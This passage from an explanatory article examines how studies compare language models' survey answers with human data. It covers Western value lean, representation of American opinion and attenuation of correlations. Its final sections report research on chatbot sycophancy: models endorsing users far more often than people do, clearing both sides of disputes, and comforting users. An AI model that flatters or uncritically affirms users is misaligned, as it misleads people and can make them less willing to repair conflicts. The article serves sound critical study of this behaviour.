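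The full results are a little more mixed than Libovický's conclusion that all the models' answers were more rigidly connected than people's. When Llama 3 gave only a number, its correlations were weaker than Americans' (0.90), and several setups were about as close to China as the United States is (0.92). Better averages went with worse structure for the Mistral model and Llama 3, but not for EuroLLM or Qwen.

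The number of runs also affects this test. With 100 runs, each correlation has a random error of about 0.1, compared with about 0.02 for the 2,596 American respondents. These errors make a model's correlations look stronger overall, even if its answers to different questions are unrelated.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues reached a similar result in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (January 2026) by comparing groups instead of individual respondents or runs. They took ten groups from the World Values Survey, including men, women, Germans, liberals and old people, and calculated each group's average answer to each question. In this test, two questions are correlated if the groups that score high on one also score high on the other.

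They tried two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer like each group. One was to describe the group in the prompt. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model trained on posts from Reddit forums where people from the group answer questions. For each version, they drew 500 answers to each of 193 questions. OpinionGPT matched the groups' separate answers better overall, but the prompts did better on the correlations:

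| Source of the answers | Match with people's correlations (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| People's averages shuffled between groups | About 0 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 |
| Group described in the prompt | 0.16 |
| One random half of the respondents compared with the other half | 0.999 |

Both methods therefore recovered very little of the structure. The bottom row shows that sampling error in the human data cannot be the reason. It does not rule out systematic error, because respondents in both halves answered the same translations and had the same response styles. The result also comes from one small model and from correlations across only ten groups, some of which overlap.

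### How random error weakens correlations

Random error in people's answers is another possible reason why models' correlations look too strong. If two measures both contain random error, the correlation between them is weaker than the correlation between the things they measure. This is called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

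Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If two attitudes have a true correlation of 0.5 and the questions about them have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.35. A model that reproduced the attitudes without the random error would show a correlation of 0.5 and appear to exaggerate it.

If every survey question had a reliability of about 0.6, attenuation from unreliable answers could roughly account for Americans' correlations being weaker than the Mistral model's (1.66/2.80 ≈ 0.59). It could not account for a different pattern, such as a positive correlation where Americans' is negative. The model's stronger correlations are a fault if it is meant to stand in for survey respondents, because it should then reproduce their inconsistency, but not necessarily if it is meant to reflect their values.

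Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models 816 Chinese people's answers to a personality questionnaire and had the models predict the same people's answers to nine others. Correlations between the questionnaires were about 1.4 times as strong in Gemini 2.5's predictions as in the people's real answers. Measurement error alone would produce nearly the same ratio if every questionnaire had a reliability of 0.7 (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). When the researchers corrected the human correlations for attenuation, the ratio came close to 1.

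A later study, *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026), did a similar test with 272 Taiwanese students and smaller models, and found that noise was only part of the explanation. After the same kind of correction, the correlations of models with at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39 times as strong as people's. The studies used different questionnaires, people and models, so it is unclear which result is more typical. Both suggest that a study should correct for attenuation before it calls a model's answers too coherent.

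The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, which is false if the same response style affects both. It also becomes unstable when reliability is low. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), one version of the correction gave impossible correlations (above 1) in 42 percent of resamples for one task.

Attenuation also limits how well a model can match noisy scores. Even a perfect model's expected correlation with them is at most the square root of their reliability, or 0.8 for scores with a reliability of 0.64. This limit is the counterpart of the noise ceiling for labels.

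The ceiling can be far above what one person achieves. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) studies ratings of language learners' speech. The average fluency rating from 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979, which puts the ceiling at 0.99, but a single trained rater correlated with that average at 0.62. A model with a correlation of 0.7 would be well below the ceiling but still do better than a typical rater.

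### Repeating the comparison with other people

A second source of human data helps most when its flaws differ from those of the first. Libovický and Williams's team both used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, so their agreement is not evidence that the survey is accurate.

Wightman and colleagues provide a better check. They found a Western tilt with the European Social Survey, which has its own samples, questions and translations, so the tilt is much less likely to be an artefact of the World Values Survey. Their finding supports the direction of the gap more than its exact size, because the two surveys can place the same country more than half a standard deviation apart.

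Models' answers were also too tightly connected when compared with other human data. *Plausible but Not Valid* gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked them to fill in workplace questionnaires. In a follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the typical correlation between two questions was 0.36 for the models, compared with 0.22 for all 263 employees and 0.25 for the 100 whose profiles the models had received. Together with the Chinese and Taiwanese results, this is good evidence that many models' answers are more coherent than people's recorded answers. It is weaker evidence that they are more coherent than people's actual views, because attenuation could explain much of the difference.

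The Lithuanian study also shows why a model's score should be compared with a human score. The best model scored 0.81 out of 1 for overall resemblance to the employees, but the 100 employees' real answers scored only 0.89. Only about 0.08 of the model's 0.19 shortfall from a perfect score could therefore be attributed to the model. A simple statistical program that used other employees' answers and no language model scored 0.82.

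### What a study has to report

Readers can do these calculations only if the study reports the necessary information. In Libovický's list of 25 studies, one does not specify how the researchers drew the model's answers, and Libovický put a question mark next to the method for seven others. The choice of method changed one model's score from 0.022 to 0.188, so the scores in those eight studies are hard to interpret.

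Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities have a reporting standard that could serve as an example. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with 23 experts for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, a report should include the number of test items, an example item, the exact model version, how the testers prompted it, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions. If the test compares the model with people, the report should also describe the participants, how the testers recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's.

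For a comparison of values, a similar list would include:

- the survey, its wave, the interview dates in each country and the version of the dataset
- the number of people who answered each question, the share who did not, and the weights
- the wording and language of every question, for the people and for the model, and any questions left out
- the model's version, the instructions it received, how the researchers drew its answers, the number of runs and the refusal rate
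- the score with the answer options reversed and with at least one other wording
- the distance between at least two groups of people on the same questions and metric
- the size of gap that would count as misalignment, chosen before the test

The last item matters because researchers can choose among many prompts, metrics and countries, and could keep the combination that gives the most striking result. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the plan in advance and having others try to break the finding by varying the test. STREAM similarly asks what result would have shown a conclusion to be wrong, and whether the testers recorded this beforehand.

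Nguyen and Ahmad recommend publishing the noise for each question and leaving out questions where it exceeds the differences between models. Publishing the noise is clearly useful, but leaving questions out is riskier, because it would have removed a median of four of their ten questions per model, and the questions removed would have differed between models. Abortion was among the noisiest topics, so the remaining questions might also be a poorer measure of the values people disagree on most.

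A reporting standard does not guarantee a good test, since a study could describe a badly translated questionnaire in full detail. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard, STREAM, covers only the quality of reporting. Developers also don't always meet such standards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable gaps, especially in example items and details of how the testers had prompted the models.

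Studies of values often don't report how far apart two countries are on the same questions. Readers can calculate this themselves if a study names its questions and uses a public survey.

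## Three claims of misalignment put through the checks

Three claims about language models have spread well beyond the papers they came from: that models lean towards Western values, that they misrepresent American opinion, and that they flatter people more than other people would. The human data behind these claims range from Pew's randomly recruited panel to the top comments under Reddit posts.

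### Models lean towards Western values

In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues reported that models' answers to psychological measures were unusual by world standards and most resembled those of WEIRD populations. Tao and colleagues, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, then gave five GPT models ten questions from the WVS and its European counterpart. Eight cover happiness, trust, authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride, and the other two are short indices of political priorities and of independence in children.

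Tao and colleagues used the answers to place the models on Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's cultural map. The map's axes are the two combinations of answers on which countries differ most, as identified by principal component analysis. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

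Nguyen and Ahmad repeated this in 2026 with twelve models and the 88 countries that had complete data on all ten questions. Two models refused too many questions to have a position. The table shows the positions of the other ten when the prompt had a neutral tone.

| Model | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (−) to secular-rational (+) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |
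| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 |

All ten models are on the self-expression side of the map, and GPT-4o is less than half a unit from the average position that Tao and colleagues found. But the models are split on the other axis, with six above zero and four below. Several Latin American countries are also on the self-expression side, so a high self-expression score is not unique to the West.

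The lean isn't refuted by noise exceeding the signal in 49 of 117 cases, because that signal is the spread between models, while the lean is a difference between models and countries. Suppose every model answers 9 or 10 when asked how justifiable homosexuality is, and people in some country average 2. The models would barely differ from one another, so the ratio of noise to signal would be high, but all of them would clearly be more permissive than that country.

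The noise does undermine claims about a particular model's position. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote their prompts in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are 2.39 units apart in the table, so a paper that called one of them more Western based on a single prompt could easily be reporting an effect of tone. Tone casts less doubt on the direction of the lean. On average, the friendly and combative tones both pushed the models further towards self-expression, so the neutral prompt gives the more cautious result.

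The positions are also too extreme. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini always gave the highest possible answer, 10, to the question about homosexuality. A country could average 10 only if every respondent chose it. On that question, these models are therefore more extreme than any real population, including Swedes, so calling them "close to" Western publics is misleading. They differ from Western publics in the same direction as Western publics differ from everyone else.

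All the prompts were in English, which favours English-speaking countries and could exaggerate the lean. However, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that prompts in a country's own language usually brought models only slightly closer to its people. Response styles and the privacy of the interview could also exaggerate the lean, though they could move people's answers either way. Sokolov found the questions on homosexuality and abortion comparable across all WVS countries, so the human data for these two is the safest of the ten to use.

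Wightman and colleagues found the same lean with a different survey and much newer models, which is the best evidence that these flaws did not create it. They also found a closer match with richer people. This fits the results of *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), in which Qi, Papyshev and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with 64 countries and territories on 47 WVS questions. National income and being Western each predicted a closer match after the researchers controlled for the other and for three more national traits. East Asian countries and Russia also matched fairly well, so the divide is not simply between the West and the rest.

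Qi and colleagues call wealth the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of −0.47 compared with −0.32 for being Western (negative means a smaller distance). That ranking is doubtful because the two coefficients aren't directly comparable. They coded Western countries as 1 and the others as −1, so being Western rather than non-Western apparently lowers the distance by twice the coefficient, or 0.64 standard deviations. A rise of one standard deviation in income lowers it by 0.47. The effect of being Western is also only just significant (p = 0.047). Both traits probably matter, but 64 countries are too few to tell which matters more.

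Nobody has established the cause. Tao and colleagues blamed the models' training data. Nguyen and Ahmad object that the three Qwen models, built in China and trained heavily on Chinese text, lean the same way as the American ones. They also tested AceGPT, a model with extra training in Arabic, but it refused to answer the question about national pride in every version of the prompt. When they used the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, as an illustration, AceGPT landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. These results count against the idea that some training in a language is enough to give a model that culture's values. They are weaker evidence against training data in general as the cause, because a Chinese model may still be trained on a great deal of English text, and AceGPT's developers started from an existing model.

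Stated carefully, the claim is that models tend to give more permissive, self-expressive answers than most of the world's population, and that their answers match those of people in rich and Western countries better than those of people elsewhere. The data do not support the conclusion that a particular model has the values of a particular country.

### Models misrepresent American opinion

Santurkar and colleagues made this claim in 2023 using their OpinionQA dataset. It contains 1,498 questions from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, and the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats, Mormons and people aged 65 or over. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete. For each question, they used the normalised Wasserstein distance to compare the probabilities the model assigned to the letters "A", "B" and so on with people's answers.

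All 60 groups were closer to the American public than any of the nine models was. Models trained only on internet text were closest to people who were politically moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. All the models poorly matched people who were over 65, were widowed or often attended religious services. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped a little but did not remove the differences between groups, even though the researchers counted only the best of three prompts for each question.

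The human data are about as good as such data get. They come from a random panel, and the researchers used its weights. With 5,000 respondents and a design effect of 2, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. Refusals are a bigger worry, because the panel's response rate is about 3 percent. But OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, and its answers gave Joe Biden over 99 percent approval. The poll's age matters for that question because presidential approval changes from month to month, but Biden's approval never came near 99 percent. No plausible error in the panel could make a unanimous public look divided.

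Sampling error matters more for small groups. If a group has 100 respondents in a poll and splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, its recorded share will differ from its true share by about 4 points on average, just by chance. These errors don't cancel out over many questions, so a model that matched the group perfectly would still appear about 0.04 away. This could make Mormons look slightly less well represented than they are, but it can't explain the result for people over 65, because that group is large.

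Unlike most studies of its kind, this one reports distances between groups of people, but its best-known comparison is loose. The researchers say that most models agree with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. The models' score covers every topic in the dataset, while the parties' score covers only climate change, on which they are famously divided. Comparing the models with the 60 groups avoids this problem but somewhat favors the groups, because each group is part of the public it is compared with. Women, for example, are half of the public, so their distance from it is only half their distance from men.

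The more serious problem is with the models' answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a government survey whose 2019 data cover about 3.2 million people. The questions cover facts such as a person's sex, their health insurance and whether they have given birth in the past year. Americans divide almost evenly on the question about sex, while nearly everyone answers "no" to the one about giving birth. A given model's answers were about equally spread out on both.

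The researchers suspected that the models were responding to the letters, so they shuffled the options and measured how often each model chose "A":

A-bias = P(the model chooses "A") − 1/*k*

Here *k* is the number of options. With two options, a model that ignores the letters chooses "A" half the time over all the orderings, so its A-bias is zero. All the models had a substantial bias, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all the orderings, the models without further training gave every option nearly the same probability, whatever the question. This would be expected if the letter had determined the answer, because each option is labelled "A" equally often.

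Further training made the answers less evenly split but did not reliably bring them closer to Americans' answers. GPT-4 came closest, but on 19 of the 25 questions its answers were still nearer to an even split than to the census data.

A model has neither a sex nor children, so questions about sex and childbirth are an odd test for it, and an even split is arguably a reasonable response. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reanalysed the questions that Santurkar's team had used and found a pattern that changes how to read the results for groups. A model that spreads its answers evenly will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, even though it favours no view. The table shows this for a yes-or-no question, where the normalised Wasserstein distance is the difference between the shares answering "yes".

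| Group's answers (yes / no, %) | Distance from a model that splits 50 / 50 | Distance from a model that always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 55 / 45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In Pew's polls, moderates, lower-income people, Protestants and Catholics were the most evenly divided groups in their categories, and people over 65 and widowed people were the least. Santurkar and colleagues reported that models represented the first set of groups well and the second badly. Models also matched evenly divided groups better in the WVS and Pew data that Durmus and colleagues used, so this pattern may also explain part of the Western tilt they reported in 2023. It can't explain the positions on the cultural map, because a model that always answers 10 is as far from an even split as possible.

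Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the options and report that their results held. The two papers conflict less than they seem to. A model that answers at random misrepresents the public, with or without shuffling, but its answers are not evidence that it shares the outlook of moderate Protestants.

The shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people after feedback training is harder to judge. Santurkar and colleagues point out that these groups resemble the crowdworkers who rated answers for OpenAI, hardly any of whom were over 65. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift could come from the models' bias towards certain answer letters. Both explanations predict a poor match with older people. Researchers could test between them using questions on which older people are more evenly divided than younger people. If a model still matched younger people better on those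 questions, its opinions would be the better explanation.

Recent studies of current models use different evidence. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report Political Compass scores for models without human answers to compare them with, so the scores can't show whether a model is left of the American public. Bang and colleagues used new American polls, but they tested how well models predict Americans' answers, and a model's predictions may differ from the views it gives as its own.

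The study supports only a fairly narrow claim. When researchers made the models of 2023 choose from lettered options, the models did not reproduce the range of American opinion, and some of those with feedback training reduced it to a single answer. The study is poor evidence about which Americans the older models without feedback training resembled, and it provides none about the models people use today.

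### Chatbots flatter people more than other people would

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. The best-known study of it in personal advice is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The team tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, between March and August 2025, so the rates describe an earlier generation of chatbots. They used three sets of prompts:

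| Prompts | Human comparison | People who endorsed the user's action | Models that did, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | A Reddit reply or a professional columnist's answer | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole" | The verdict in the top comment | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts | None | – | 47% |

The Decoder describes one case in which someone asked whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

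On the advice requests, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. People endorsed them 39 percent of the time, and the researchers report that the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. The paper's abstract describes models as affirming users "49% more often than humans", which, read as a ratio, would mean a rise from 39 percent to only 58 percent.

That rate covers only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly opposed what the user had done, a median of 885 of the 3,027 advice replies per model. A typical model endorsed the user outright in about a quarter of all its replies and opposed the user in about 4 percent, and the rest were neutral or only implied a view. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that models still endorsed users far more than people did under other ways of counting, so this choice affects the size of the gap more than its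 direction.

The 0 percent figure for people on "Am I the Asshole" was determined by the selection of posts rather than measured, because the researchers chose posts whose top comment said the poster was in the wrong. A new set of readers would surely excuse some of the 2,000 posters. If they excused one in five, the gap would shrink from 51 points to 31. The selection also errs in only one direction, because it includes posts with a careless or unusually harsh top comment and excludes posts with an unusually kind one.

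Top comments are a weaker standard than the 95 percent agreement that Hendrycks and colleagues required for ETHICS, because a post can have a top comment even when its readers are divided. The voters are anonymous volunteers, so nobody can weight their votes to match a population. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts may reflect the norms of one community, but they report that their result also held when crowdworkers judged the posts. This gives the result some support, because the paid workers' judgments have different flaws from the voters'.

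A stranger's public verdict is also an unusual kind of human response. The forum's name invites blunt judgment, and commenters write for an audience that upvotes sharp replies. They will never meet the poster or live with the result. A friend who hears the same story in private has reasons to be gentler, and may well take the poster's side. The advice requests have a similar problem, because both columnists and popular commenters write for readers. These conditions probably make people look less flattering than they are in ordinary life. The study shows that models side with users more than top Reddit comments and columnists do. Finding out whether models flatter people more than friends do would take recordings or reports of private conversations.

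### A test that needs no verdict from Reddit

A model that excuses someone Reddit condemned may be flattering the user, or it may have different standards. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test meant to distinguish the two. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. They then asked each model whether the narrator was in the wrong. A model with consistent standards, whatever they are, should not clear both narrators of a dispute in which one side is at fault.

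On average, the 11 models cleared both sides in 48 percent of disputes, compared with 25 percent expected from a coin toss for each verdict. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash (15 percent each) and GPT-5 (22 percent) were below the 25 percent expected by chance, while GPT-4o was at 40 percent and the seven open models were between 49 and 68 percent. The models therefore differ widely, and the results for the three lowest give little support to a general claim about chatbots.

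The test no longer depends on how harsh Reddit users are, but it still includes only disputes posted on the forum. It also forces a choice, as the trolley study did, because a model could answer only that the narrator was or was not in the wrong. People on the forum can also answer that nobody was. A model that thinks nobody was in the wrong in a family quarrel would clear both sides, and the test would count this as flattery.

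The rewriting introduces errors too. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found that 52 percent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If the missing detail is what made the other person look bad, the model is right to clear that person. Keeping only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points but left it substantial. A reduction of that size would matter little for a model at 65 percent but would remove most of the 15 percent recorded for Claude and Gemini.

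*ELEPHANT* also presents a possible remedy, which is to rewrite the prompts in the third person so that the user is no longer the person being judged. The result of this change bears on what the test measures.

| Model | Cleared both sides, first person | Cleared both sides, third person | Comforted both sides, first person | Comforted both sides, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
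| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 64% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |

These models cleared people at almost the same rate when the story was about someone other than the user. If they had been doing it mainly to please the user, the rate should have fallen sharply. They seem to accept whichever account they are given, which is a fault in an adviser but a different one from flattery. Emotional reassurance, such as telling people that their feelings are understandable, did fall sharply in those cases, so it looks much more like a response to the user. This comparison covers only three models, but it needs no human data.

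Even a sound rate from a test may not hold in everyday use. The *ELEPHANT* team mostly accessed the models through programming interfaces. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the same kind of flattery differs between those interfaces and the chat apps most people use, which developers often tune to be warm and supportive.

### What flattery does to people

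The *Science* paper's experiments compare groups of people with each other, so Reddit's harshness cannot cause their main effects. In one experiment, 800 Americans recruited through Prolific each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified or to one instructed to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends by about 0.5 points.

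Two further experiments with 1,605 people used written scenarios and found larger effects in the same direction. The researchers took these scenarios from Reddit, choosing ones in which the forum had blamed the poster. An experiment can measure whether an agreeable reply changes minds without using the forum's verdict. The verdict matters for calling the change harmful, because people who become surer that they were right are mistaken only if they were wrong. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been right.

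The crowdworkers' usual faults do less damage here than in a comparison with a model, because careless participants would have ended up in both groups and made the difference between them smaller. The lack of a neutral chatbot is a bigger limitation. Without one, the one-point gap could be due to agreement making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. The researchers say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. A third group who wrote about their conflict but got no reply would show how much of the effect comes from the flattery.
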